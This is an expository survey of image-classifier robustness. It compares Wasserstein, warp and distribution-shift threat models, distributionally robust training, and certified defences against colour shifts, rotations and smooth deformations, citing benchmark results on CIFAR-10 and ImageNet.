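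These are good results for networks that never trained on Wasserstein perturbations. Under the same attack, Wu and colleagues' best Wasserstein-trained network keeps 56.8% accuracy at the smaller radius of 0.005. If its accuracy kept falling by about five points per 0.001, the network would reach about 47% at 0.007 and 32% at 0.01, almost the same as the plain ℓ2-trained network. This comparison is rough because it extends a trend and the two groups trained their networks differently, but it suggests that Wasserstein training may offer little advantage over ℓ2 training, even against Wasserstein attacks.

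The Wasserstein ball includes images outside the ℓ2 limit. An average CIFAR-10 pixel value is about half of full brightness, and moving all of it to the next pixel changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.7, which exceeds the training limit of 0.5. At radius 0.007, an attacker can make about 21 such moves, for an ℓ2 distance of about 3. As far as this attack could find, the network therefore tolerates some changes much larger in ℓ2 distance than any in its training.

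ℓ∞ training carries over less well. Among the images that withstood the attack used in training, 69% also withstood the Wasserstein attack at 0.007 with ℓ2 training, compared with 55% with ℓ∞ training. A likely reason is that exact Wasserstein attacks change a few pixels a lot. An ℓ2 limit allows some concentration of that kind, but an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows none.

The warp results matter more for real distortions. The plain ℓ2-trained network is about as accurate as the best Wasserstein-trained one under Wasserstein attack, but its accuracy falls below 1% under the warp. The sizes of the two attacks are not comparable, so the warp may be the stronger attack. Still, a network can evidently withstand small, scattered movements of pixel mass while having almost no defence against smooth ones, which were the original reason for the Wasserstein threat model.

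### A penalty on sensitivity

Variation regularisation is meant to make robustness carry over to attacks that are unknown during training. Dai and colleagues call the threat model used in training the source, S, and the one faced later the target, T. They assume that T includes everything in S and more, so their tests combine each new attack with the one used in training.

They split a network f into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier. The variation of h over a threat model N is

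V(h, N) = E [ max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ], with x₁ and x₂ both in N(x)

where N(x) is the set of images that the threat model allows in place of x, and E is the average over the data. Variation measures how far apart an attacker can push the features of two versions of the same image. Dai and colleagues proved that

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσ · V(h, T)

Here L is the average worst-case loss under each threat model, and ρ and σ limit how fast the loss and the final classifier can change. If the features barely change anywhere within T, the loss cannot rise much when the attacker switches from S to T.

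Someone who does not know T cannot measure V(h, T), so the argument depends on a function that bounds variation over T by variation over S. Dai and colleagues proved that such a function exists for linear feature extractors and ℓp limits, as long as the extractor does not stretch some directions vastly more than others. They have no proof for real networks, but they computed the variation of 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each source, and a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the results for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ targets. They have no such proof or plot for Wasserstein balls.

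During training, the method adds λ · V(h, S) to the usual adversarial loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It estimates the variation, V(h, S), by perturbing two copies of each image at once to push their outputs as far apart as it can.

The penalty helped most against warps, raising the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy from 0.8% to 34.4%. Against the elastic attack of Kang and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 13.5% to 25.7% with ℓ2 training and from 25.2% to 29.6% with ℓ∞ training. It lowered clean accuracy by 3 points with ℓ2 training and by 10 with ℓ∞ training.

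Against Wasserstein attacks at radius 0.007, the penalty added only 2.5 points with ℓ2 training and 3.5 with ℓ∞ training. The apparent 16-point gain at radius 0.01 with ℓ2 training is doubtful, because the network trained with ℓ2 and the penalty lost less than a point when the radius rose from 0.007 to 0.01, while the other three networks lost between 9 and 14. A stalled attack or a misprint would explain that better than real robustness.

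The theory behind the penalty is also loose. In one test, Dai and colleagues used it to predict the loss of an ℓ∞-trained network when the attacker's budget doubled, and the predicted loss was 12.85 while the measured loss was 2.44. Training on attacks known in advance still works much better than the penalty. Against a combination of ℓ2, ℓ∞, warp and recolouring attacks, a ResNet-18 trained on all four kept 27% accuracy, while the networks with the penalty kept about 11%.

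Dai and colleagues also describe an earlier method that gave some robustness to ℓ∞, ℓ2 and Wasserstein attacks without using any attack in training. One part of the method penalised differences between the network's output for an image with a random perturbation added and its output for the same image with that perturbation subtracted. Like the ℓ2 result, this suggests that networks resist small Wasserstein attacks largely because they are insensitive to small changes in general, and that they do not need to be trained on attacks that move pixel mass.

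### Random distortions instead of attacks

Training on elastic warps looks much better when the warps are random. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, compared adversarial training with training on six random distortions: elastic warps, wave-shaped warps, occlusion by a large dot, Gaussian noise, blur and changes in colour saturation. They fine-tuned ResNet-152 networks on five datasets, including CIFAR-10 and collections of bird and car photographs. To make the comparison fair, they set each distortion, and an ℓ∞ attack, to a strength that lowered a standard network's accuracy by 10 points.

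Adversarial training made the networks worse on the random distortions. It sometimes doubled the original 10-point drop, as with occlusion on the bird photographs. Training on random distortions generally helped with the ℓ∞ attack. It recovered the whole drop on the bird and car datasets and reduced it to 2 or 3 points on two datasets of animals and everyday objects. Training on elastic warps, waves or occlusion carried over best, but none of the three helped with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, training on elastic warps also didn't help with waves, or vice versa, although the two distortions look similar.

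The success against ℓ∞ attacks is less impressive than it sounds, because an attack that lowers a standard network's accuracy by only 10 points is very mild. At the perturbation sizes ordinarily used, ℓ∞ attacks reduce that accuracy to almost zero. Gulshad and colleagues did not show that random warps would protect against these stronger attacks.

Their result on adversarial training also conflicts with *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, which found that ℓp training improved accuracy on 15 corruptions. Both studies used CIFAR-10, so the dataset alone cannot explain the conflict. The poor transfer that Kang and colleagues found is easier to reconcile with the good transfer from random elastic warps, because they trained on the worst warp an attacker could find and tested against other worst-case attacks, many of them far larger.

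### From edited images to new photographs

All these tests edit existing images. A classifier in use also faces natural distribution shift, a change in how images are taken or collected. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined whether robustness to edited images predicts robustness to such shifts. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, and 86 of the networks used a method intended to improve robustness.

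A more accurate network usually does better on every test set, so Taori and colleagues first removed that effect. They define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary networks with the same standard accuracy usually reach. A positive ρ means that a network does better under the shift than its standard accuracy would predict.

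They then compared effective robustness on edited images with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newer test set made by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. The correlation was weak for common corruptions (0.24) and near zero for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks (−0.05). Robustness to brightness changes or Gaussian blur predicted robustness to shifts between datasets somewhat better than robustness to most other edits did, but training on either one did not produce substantial effective robustness to those shifts.

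The results for video are more relevant to pixel movement. Taori and colleagues took a frame from each video and searched about 20 nearby frames for the one a network classified worst. Frames this close together look nearly the same to a person, and much of the difference between them comes from small movements of the camera or the object. Networks trained against ℓp attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. But among ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second. The adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy from the original frame to the worst one, but started from a lower accuracy. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they rotated CIFAR-10 photographs by small angles.

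One exception is a network with a noise-removing design that was trained with ℓp attacks. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, it had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than the comparable network without those changes.

*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) extended this work to networks pretrained on images with captions. Three such networks kept more than 90% of their ImageNet accuracy under natural shifts. One of them was a large version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image–caption pairs. It kept 94% under natural shifts but only 68% under artificial ones such as noise, blur and compression. No network in the comparison kept 90% under artificial shifts.

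The comparison also includes an adversarially trained, smoothed ResNet-50. It kept 65% of its accuracy under artificial shifts and 39% under natural ones, while an ordinary ResNet-34 kept 47% and 42%. Adversarial training seems to have helped with artificial shifts but not natural ones, although the two networks differ in other ways and the ResNet-50 was only 44% accurate before any shift.

### Pretraining, data and model size

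Recent work relies more on large pretrained networks, which improve robustness to unseen perturbations. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, using only ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. It then tested them on clean images, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and common corruptions. The best configuration, which used a large convolutional network pretrained on a 22,000-class version of ImageNet, averaged 66% accuracy over all datasets and tests. On two of the datasets, the best networks exceeded 80% accuracy on every type of test.

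Adversarial pretraining helped most when fine-tuning was limited. Adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only five passes through the data, and again when it changed only the final layer. When fine-tuning lasted 50 passes and could change every layer, the best of them ranked ninth out of 80 combinations.

In this study, accuracies on different types of test rose and fell together, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 (0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones). The 2025 study measured something different from what Taori and colleagues measured, whose results look less encouraging. It did not remove the effect of general accuracy, so a network that is better at everything strengthens every correlation. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* does cite later work in which robustness to edited images predicted robustness to natural shifts much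 better once the tests covered a wide range of edits.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The distortions included colour changes, coloured masks laid over the image, inserted objects, common corruptions and artistic renditions. Most of these add or remove light instead of moving it. After distortion, a ResNet-50 misclassified close to 50% of the images it had previously labelled correctly, compared with 10.3% for the largest DINOv2 network.

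On average, that failure rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Large networks usually have large training sets, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted the two effects together:

failure rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

By this formula, increasing the training set from 1.2 million to 22 billion images at a fixed model size would lower the failure rate by only 2 points, while increasing the model from the size of a ResNet-50 to that of the largest DINOv2 network would lower it by about 21. Data quality also seems to matter, since DINOv2 was trained on 142 million curated images and did better than networks trained on more than a hundred times as many.

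None of these distortions was optimised against a particular network, and scale helps less when an attacker optimises them that way. On Kang and colleagues' benchmark, pretraining on about a billion images raised a network's average score from 13.4 to 19.0, while ℓ2 training reached 50.7.

Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images covered by coloured geometric masks. The gain carried over to masks of other shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to masks in new colours. They concluded that networks learn to tolerate changes in geometry and colour separately. If so, a network that handled every movement of pixel mass might still fail when the colours change.

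## Does Wasserstein robustness over whole datasets cover real-world change?

Wasserstein robustness over whole datasets only partly covers real-world change. Most methods measure the distance between images in pixel values, and by that measure many ordinary changes are still far too large to be covered. In a September 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, two new methods of this kind did slightly better on simulated corruptions than ordinary training did, but worse on newly collected photographs. A distance designed for one specific change, such as a shift in hue, gives much stronger guarantees, but only for that change.

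### Two distances with the same name

The Wasserstein ball around a single image limits how far brightness may move between pixels. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst dataset within a given distance of the one it has. It applies the same mathematics to whole collections of images, with probability moving instead of brightness. In a test set of 10,000 photographs, each photograph carries one ten-thousandth of the probability, and a transport plan matches it with the altered photograph that replaces it. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, between their own work and the image-level attacks and defences of Wong and colleagues and of Levine and Feizi.

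The training problem is

min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)], subject to W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε

where θ stands for the network's parameters, ℓ is the loss on an image x with label y, P is the training distribution, and Q is any other distribution within distance ε. The distance itself is

W_p(P, Q) = (min over π of E_π[d(x, x′)^p])^(1/p)

where π is a way of matching the images in P with those in Q, and d is the ground cost, the price of turning one image into another. The researcher is free to choose d. The methods below all keep labels fixed, so a photograph of a cat may change but must still count as a cat. Apart from that, d could be a pixel norm, the amount by which someone turned a colour dial, or even the image-level Wasserstein distance, though none of these methods uses that.

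The exponent p determines how the attacker can divide the budget among images. With p = ∞, no image may move further than ε, so the attacker solves a separate problem for each image. If d is a pixel norm, training against this attacker is ordinary adversarial training. With p = 1 the limit applies to the average distance, and with p = 2 to the average squared distance, so the attacker can leave some images unchanged and move others further than ε.

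### What a shared budget allows

With a pixel-norm ground cost, image changes don't have to conserve pixel mass. For example, dimming a photograph by 3% lowers even a white pixel by fewer than eight brightness steps. This fits within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, although the equal-mass Wasserstein ball excludes it.

An attacker can make larger changes only if they affect few images. The table gives the largest share of a dataset that an attacker could change in each way, calculated from the definition with ε = 8/255 and an ℓ∞ ground cost.

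| Change to each affected image | ℓ∞ distance | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimming by 3% | 0.03 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise of up to 16 brightness steps | 0.06 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Halving the brightness | 0.5 | 0% | 0.4% | 6% |
| Shifting a black-and-white edge by one pixel | 1 | 0% | 0.1% | 3% |

Nightfall or a badly mounted camera affects nearly every photograph in a collection. Sharing the budget across images hardly helps with such changes, because there are few unaffected images to leave budget for the others. A shared budget suits an attacker who can choose which images to alter, and two of the recent papers study only that case.

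### Two methods tested only on attacks

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, started with five CIFAR-10 networks that already resisted ordinary ℓ∞ attacks. They trained these for up to 20 more passes through the data against an attacker with a shared budget, using p = 2 and ε = 8/255. To a first approximation, the best such attack changes every pixel of an image x by

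ε · ‖∇J(x)‖₁ / √(E‖∇J‖₁²)

where ‖∇J(x)‖₁ adds up how strongly the attacker's objective J responds to each pixel. Images with a stronger response therefore get more of the budget. Images that the network already misclassifies get none, because J is flat there.

The extra training raised accuracy under shared-budget attacks for all five networks, by 1 to 10 points. The largest gain was from 43.8% to 53.4%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1 to 4 points. Under ordinary per-image attacks, the two networks that had trained only on CIFAR-10 gained 2 or 3 points, and the three that had also trained on external or synthetic images lost 1 to 3. Bai and colleagues did not test corruptions, shifts or new photographs.

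Their accuracies are probably too high, because stronger shared-budget attacks now exist. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that first finds adversarial images and then allocates the budget among them. For each correctly classified image, it takes small steps towards the most likely wrong labels until the network makes a mistake. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last correctly classified image and the first misclassified one, to get a misclassified image as close as possible to the original along that path. Finally, it chooses which images to change so that the budget causes the most errors.

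With p = 2, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 was 46.7% accurate under the type of attack that Bai and colleagues used for evaluation and 25.2% accurate under the new attack. The next table shows the lowest accuracy of one ResNet-18 per dataset under any attack in the comparison.

| Dataset and budget | Clean images | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
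| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 52.9% | 25.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

Networks trained to withstand changes up to a fixed limit on every image are therefore much less robust when the same limit applies only to the average change across images. These accuracies are also only upper bounds.

Le and colleagues also proved that the training objective can be misleading, because a classifier with a lower loss can be less accurate. Training needs a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A network that gives the correct label 11% and each of nine wrong labels slightly less answers correctly with a loss of 2.2, while one that gives the correct label 49% and a wrong label 51% answers incorrectly with a loss of only 0.7. The same can happen with worst-case loss over a whole Wasserstein ball. For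 every positive radius, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that one is always right within the ball and the other is almost always wrong in the worst case, yet the second has the lower worst-case cross-entropy. The proof allows any classifier, however artificial, so it does not show how often this happens in practice. Le and colleagues did find pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy under their attack was also the less accurate one. Like Bai and colleagues, they tested no natural distortions.

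### Corruptions and new photographs

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, did test them. They replaced the fixed radius with a price λ on movement, so the attacker looks for the image z that maximises

loss(z) − λ‖z − x‖²

for each training image x. A high enough price makes this problem easy to solve, but it also keeps z so close to x that training becomes almost ordinary. At a useful price, the search often gets stuck at a poor solution.

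The paper's main idea is a way to detect and correct some of these failures. In the best possible attack, no two attacked images could swap starting points and reduce the total squared distance. If two could, the attacker has wasted budget, because the swap produces the same attacked images using less of it. In a two-dimensional example from the paper, the usual search moves two points a total squared distance of 36.6, and swapping their destinations lowers this to 28.0.

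Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues built two training methods on this idea. For each image in a batch, the multi-start method tries the destinations found for the other images, then continues the search from the best one. The convex-network method trains a second neural network, whose design rules out wasteful matchings, to choose the destinations. They compared the two methods with ordinary training and standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The comparison also covers CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which are newer sets of photographs of the same ten classes, and 15 common corruptions at five levels of severity.

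| Test | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial training | Multi-start | Convex network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Strong ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 | 0.2% | 50.3% | 54.5% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 87.1% | 80.3% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 83.1% | 76.8% | 78.5% | 80.1% |
| Corruptions, level 1 | 91.5% | 87.2% | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| Corruptions, level 3 | 83.8% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
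| Corruptions, level 5 | 68.4% | 70.1% | 74.5% | 74.0% |
| Corruptions, average | 81.9% | 79.9% | 83.2% | 82.8% |

Both new methods beat standard adversarial training on every test but took about five or six times as long to train. Solving the worst-case problem more accurately therefore seems to help beyond the attack itself.

The new methods beat ordinary training by about 6 points at the highest corruption level but trailed it at the two lowest, and their average lead was only about 1 point. The averages combine all 15 corruptions, so they can't show whether the gain came only from noise and blur or also from fog and contrast loss, which change pixels much more than the training attack did.

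Ordinary training was clearly better on new photographs. It started with higher clean accuracy and also lost less of it. Its accuracy fell 6.0 points between the original test set and CIFAR-10.1, while the new methods lost about 9. On CIFAR-10.2 it lost 10.0 points, the convex-network method 11.3 and the multi-start method 12.9. This agrees with the ImageNet results of Taori and colleagues.

### Measuring distance by the transformation

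Kumar and colleagues chose a ground cost that ignores pixel values. They start with a transformation T(x, θ), such as a colour shift, whose settings θ control its strength. The distance between two images is the smallest setting that turns one into the other:

d(x₁, x₂) = min ‖θ‖ such that T(x₁, θ) = x₂

If no setting does so, the distance is infinite. Applying the transformation with θ₁ and then θ₂ must also have the same effect as applying it once with θ₁ + θ₂.

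Their colour shift multiplies each of the red, green and blue channels by 2 to the power of its own setting, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. Halving the red channel counts as a distance of at most 1, however bright or detailed the photograph is, but the distance in pixel values can be much larger. If red averages 0.5 in a CIFAR-10 image and another channel still reaches full brightness, halving red moves the image an ℓ2 distance of at least 8, which is 16 times the budget of the ℓ2 attack in the table above.

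To get a guarantee, the classifier applies a random transformation to each image before labelling it. This is a form of randomized smoothing, but with one random copy per image instead of a vote over thousands. Their Theorem 1 then gives

accuracy on Q ≥ accuracy on P − ψ(ε)

for every distribution Q within distance ε of P, where both accuracies are those of the randomised classifier. The function ψ limits how much the random copies of two images can differ, given the distance between the images.

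The proof has three steps:

1. Match each original image with its shifted version, using the cheapest transport plan.
2. For each pair, compare the random copies of the two images. Where the two sets of copies overlap, the classifier behaves identically, so its chance of being right can differ by at most the part that does not overlap, which is at most ψ(d).
3. Average over all pairs. Because ψ flattens out as distance grows, the average of ψ(d) is no larger than ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

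For colour shifts with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the settings, ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2·σ)), where erf is the error function. At an average distance of 1, accuracy can fall by at most 4 points if σ = 10 and at most 47 points if σ = 0.8. More noise gives a better guarantee, but the classifier must then recognise images with heavily altered colours.

Kumar and colleagues removed the loss term for two kinds of change, hue shifts and colour shifts. A hue shift rotates every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel. If the classifier first applies a random rotation drawn from the full circle, the original and any hue-shifted copy produce the same distribution of random images. For colour shifts, the classifier picks one channel at random, rescales its brightest value to 1 and sets the other two channels to zero. Multiplying a channel by a constant then has no effect. Certified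 accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.9% under hue shifts and 87.1% under colour shifts of any size, with 99.9% statistical confidence. Each certificate took about 25 seconds to compute.

The certificate for brightness and saturation weakens with distance. If the settings are drawn uniformly from 0 to a, accuracy can fall by at most ε/a at distance ε, which is about 8 percentage points when ε = 1 and a = 12. The brightness change adds the same amount of light to every pixel and then rescales the image, which lowers the contrast, so it resembles haze more than dimming.

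These certificates cover colour changes that the equal-mass Wasserstein ball excludes, but they have two important limits.

Wasserstein certificates guarantee average accuracy, not the label of any particular image. The radius ε limits only the average distance, so a few images may have changed far more than the rest, and the classifier may get all of those wrong. Even the hue certificate, which holds at any distance, guarantees only that each image's chance of a correct label is the same as before the shift, so a 30% chance stays at 30%. The classifier also labels just one randomly altered copy of each image, so it can give the same photograph different labels at different times. Kumar and colleagues state that the guarantee does not concern "the stability of any particular prediction". Someone who needs to trust one specific answer would need a certificate for that image.

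The distance also becomes infinite if anything besides the colour shift changes. A photograph with a perfect colour shift and one altered pixel is generally outside the ball at every radius. Real colour casts come with noise, overexposed areas and shadows that differ across the scene. Even rounding the shifted values to whole brightness steps, as an image file does, breaks the exact match the theorem assumes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed distance functions may not suit more complicated shifts, and leave weather to future work.

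### Allowing a few images to change completely

A ball in the Lévy-Prokhorov distance also allows extreme changes to a small share of the data. It has two parameters, a radius r and a share ρ. Up to a share ρ of the data may change arbitrarily, and the rest may move by at most r. When ρ = 0, it is the ∞-Wasserstein ball.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies both models of shift, but applies them to scores instead of images. In conformal prediction, a classifier returns a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a stated probability, such as 90%. Each label gets a score for how badly it fits the image, for example 1 minus the probability that the network gives it, and the set contains every label whose score is below a threshold. The threshold is roughly the 90th percentile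 of the correct labels' scores on a separate set of labelled images.

Under an ∞-Wasserstein shift, every score can rise by up to r, so the threshold must rise by r. Under a Lévy-Prokhorov shift, an attacker can also move a share ρ of the scores above any threshold, so the threshold becomes the (90% + ρ) percentile plus r.

This matters when fog ruins a few photographs and leaves the others readable. Suppose no correct label scored above 0.6 in clear weather, and fog raises 2% of the scores to 1.0 without changing the rest. The ∞-Wasserstein radius must then be at least 0.4. If the 90th percentile of the clear-weather scores was 0.5, a radius of 0.4 raises the threshold to 0.9, and the prediction set contains every label to which the network gives at least a 10% chance. In the Lévy-Prokhorov model, we can instead set ρ = 2% and r = 0, which raises the threshold only to the 92nd percentile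 of the clear-weather scores, between 0.5 and 0.6.

Working with scores avoids the problem of pixel distance, because a change that alters every pixel may barely affect the score. But the guarantee holds only with a known limit on how far the scores will shift, and measuring that shift directly requires labelled images from the new conditions. Even without a shift, the radius needed to account for a limited sample depends on properties of the score distribution that are rarely known. Long and colleagues note that practitioners usually tune the radius instead, which loses the guarantee.

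More severe distortion generally requires larger budgets. With a 90% target, the set must contain every label once ρ reaches 10% or the threshold reaches 1. The set then always includes the correct label but gives no information about which label that is.

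## Can the allowed perturbations be redrawn to match real distortions?

The allowed perturbations can be redrawn to match a real distortion if somebody names the distortion or collects examples of it in advance. CIFAR-10 classifiers now have a certified accuracy of 64% for rotations of up to 30 degrees and 87% for brightness changes of up to 40%. These guarantees cover only the named change. Broader sets of perturbations don't require knowing the distortion in advance, but so far they have produced either guarantees for very small changes or no guarantees at all.

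After getting poor results on shifts, rotations and blur, Hu and colleagues proposed either building defences that withstand a larger Wasserstein radius or shrinking the ball to exclude unrealistic changes. They describe a spectrum of threat models. The narrow end consists of named changes such as shifts and rotations, which a network can learn to handle by training on distorted images if someone knows to expect them. The broad end consists of sets such as the Wasserstein ball, which require no such knowledge but contain so many images that they are hard to defend against.

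### Limiting the ball to smooth movements

To shrink the ball, Hu and colleagues suggest limiting the variance of the movements in the transport plan Π:

V(Π) = Σij Πij ‖pj − pi‖² − ‖Σij Πij (pj − pi)‖²

Here pi is the position of pixel i, and the total mass is 1. The first term is the average squared distance that mass moves, and the second is the squared length of the average movement. In a plain shift, all the mass moves the same distance in the same direction, so the variance is zero however large the shift is.

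This set of plans is not convex, meaning a mixture of two allowed plans may not be allowed. One plan might move everything a pixel to the left and another everything a pixel to the right. Each has zero variance, but a half-and-half mixture has a variance of 1. The fast projection methods used in Wasserstein attacks rely on convexity, so Hu and colleagues could not simply add the limit to their method.

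The formula also seems to measure the wrong thing. A scattered attack that moves 0.5% of the mass by one pixel has a variance of about 0.005, because nearly all the mass stays still. Moving the mass of an evenly lit CIFAR-10 image through a 5-degree rotation gives a variance of about 1.3, so any limit loose enough to allow the rotation would also allow the attack. It would work better to limit how much movement differs between neighbouring pixels, since that difference is about 0.09 pixels in the rotation and a whole pixel in the attack.

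Their other suggestion, which they call more ad hoc, is to blur the gradient before each attack step so that nearby pixels change by similar amounts. This is easy to add, but it changes only the attack's search and leaves the ball of allowed perturbations the same size. Smooth changes in pixel values also differ from smooth movements. When a finely striped shirt shifts by one pixel, for example, adjacent pixels change in opposite directions.

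*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) does limit how differently neighbouring pixels can move, but it uses displacement fields instead of transport plans. Each pixel takes the value at a slightly displaced position, as in the elastic attacks of Kang and colleagues, so enlarging an object is no longer ruled out. No pixel may move further than δ along either axis, and the movements of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most γ.

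Their proof starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take within δ. These intervals alone include images that no smooth movement could produce, so Ruoss and colleagues add linear bounds that tie each pixel's value to its displacement, then apply the smoothness limit γ to the displacements. With δ = 0.4, the share of 100 test images certified for a small CIFAR-10 network rose from 38% with no smoothness limit to 46% with γ = 0.1 and 69% with γ = 0.001.

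The 69% figure covers only a narrow range of distortions. With γ = 0.001, displacements can differ by only 0.03 pixels across a whole row, so little remains except a rigid shift of less than half a pixel. Ruoss and colleagues' tests with a smoothness limit stopped at δ = 0.5, and a rotation of 2 degrees already moves the corners of a CIFAR-10 image further than that. They recommend specialised methods for rotations. Still, restricting the kind of movement made it possible to certify robustness to much larger movements. Shifting a whole picture by 0.4 pixels can produce a Wasserstein distance of 0.4, about 1,800 times the median radius that Levine and Feizi certified on CIFAR-10.

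Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021) show the same trade-off in *DeformRS*, which applies randomized smoothing to pixel positions. When each pixel could move independently, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60% at a radius of 2, measured as the ℓ2 norm of all pixel displacements. Shifting the whole image by two pixels moves all 1,024 pixels and has a norm of 64, so a radius of 2 covers a shift of only a sixteenth of a pixel.

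Alfarra and colleagues then built the field from a few low-frequency waves across the image, which takes 8 numbers instead of 2,048. Certified accuracy was 80% at a radius of 0.2, measured in those numbers, and the deformations in their sample images are visible ripples. They admit that it is hard to tell which deformations the radius includes. Their certificate is probably the closest existing one to what Hu and colleagues had in mind, though it depends on an assumption about the attacker that also affects certificates for rotation.

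### Letting brightness appear and disappear

Smoothness doesn't help with dimming or haze, which change the total pixel mass. Unbalanced optimal transport is a family of distances that allow such changes by letting mass be created or destroyed at a price. In a simple version, the price is κ per unit of mass:

U(x, y) = min over Π of Σij Πij Cij + κ Σi |xi − Σj Πij| + κ Σj |yj − Σi Πij|

The second term penalizes mass in the original image x that the plan doesn't send to the new image y, and the third penalizes mass in y that the plan doesn't supply from x. In the examples below, both images are divided by the original's total mass, so the original has a mass of 1 and a dimmed copy has less.

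Dimming an image by 1% then gives a distance of 0.01κ, and halving its brightness gives 0.5κ. Haze that blends a half-white, half-black row with white in equal parts adds half of the original mass, so the distance is 0.5κ whether the white pixels sit together or alternate with black ones. The ordinary distance after rescaling differed sixteenfold between those two patterns.

Destroying a unit of mass in one place and creating it in another incurs the penalty κ twice, so moving it further than 2κ pixels never gives a smaller distance. If κ is below ½, no mass moves, and the distance is κ times the summed absolute pixel differences, which is an ℓ1 threat model. If κ is very large, the distance between images of equal mass equals the ordinary Wasserstein distance.

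A ball of this kind would be even harder to defend than the one it replaces, because a radius large enough to include real lighting changes also lets an attacker draw on the image. On MNIST, a radius that covers halved brightness would let an attacker erase half of an average digit or draw about 50 white pixels anywhere in the image. Even a radius that covers only a 10% dimming allows about ten new white pixels, which may be enough to change the correct label.

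None of the Wasserstein attacks and certificates for images described so far uses this distance, although a 2015 model for blending images has a similar source term. Levine and Feizi's certificate should extend to it, because the penalty for created mass is also a sum of absolute values. The classifier would add noise to the pixels as well as to the flows between them. There is no evidence that the certified radii would be larger.

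### Certificates for named transformations

Naming the distortion has produced the largest certified changes. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, rotated each image by many random angles and returned the most common label. If rotating by β and then by γ were exactly the same as rotating once by β + γ, the usual proof would carry over from pixel noise to angles. With normally distributed angles of standard deviation σ, the label could not change for any rotation up to

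(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where pA is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, pB is an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Digital rotations don't combine this neatly. A rotated pixel usually lands between grid positions, so the software estimates its value from the surrounding pixels, a step called interpolation. Rotating twice interpolates twice, which gives a slightly different image from a single rotation by the same total angle, and rotating back doesn't restore the original.

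Fischer and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second layer of smoothing. They bounded the ℓ2 size of the interpolation error and used ordinary pixel noise to make the classifier ignore errors of that size. They also darkened the edges of the image, where a rotation loses information, and blurred it slightly to reduce the error. With 200 random rotations and 15,000 noisy copies of each, the classifier had to label 3 million copies of one CIFAR-10 image, which took about six minutes.

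After a software bug was corrected, certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees was 85% on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10. It was 50% on a ten-class version of ImageNet, but there the error bound was estimated from ten random angles instead of computed for the worst case, so the ImageNet guarantees formally hold only against random rotations.

Ignoring the interpolation error gives no proof of robustness but works well in practice. Fischer and colleagues tested networks on the worst of 100 random rotations of each CIFAR-10 image. An undefended network was 26% accurate, and adding only the vote over random rotations raised its accuracy to 85%.

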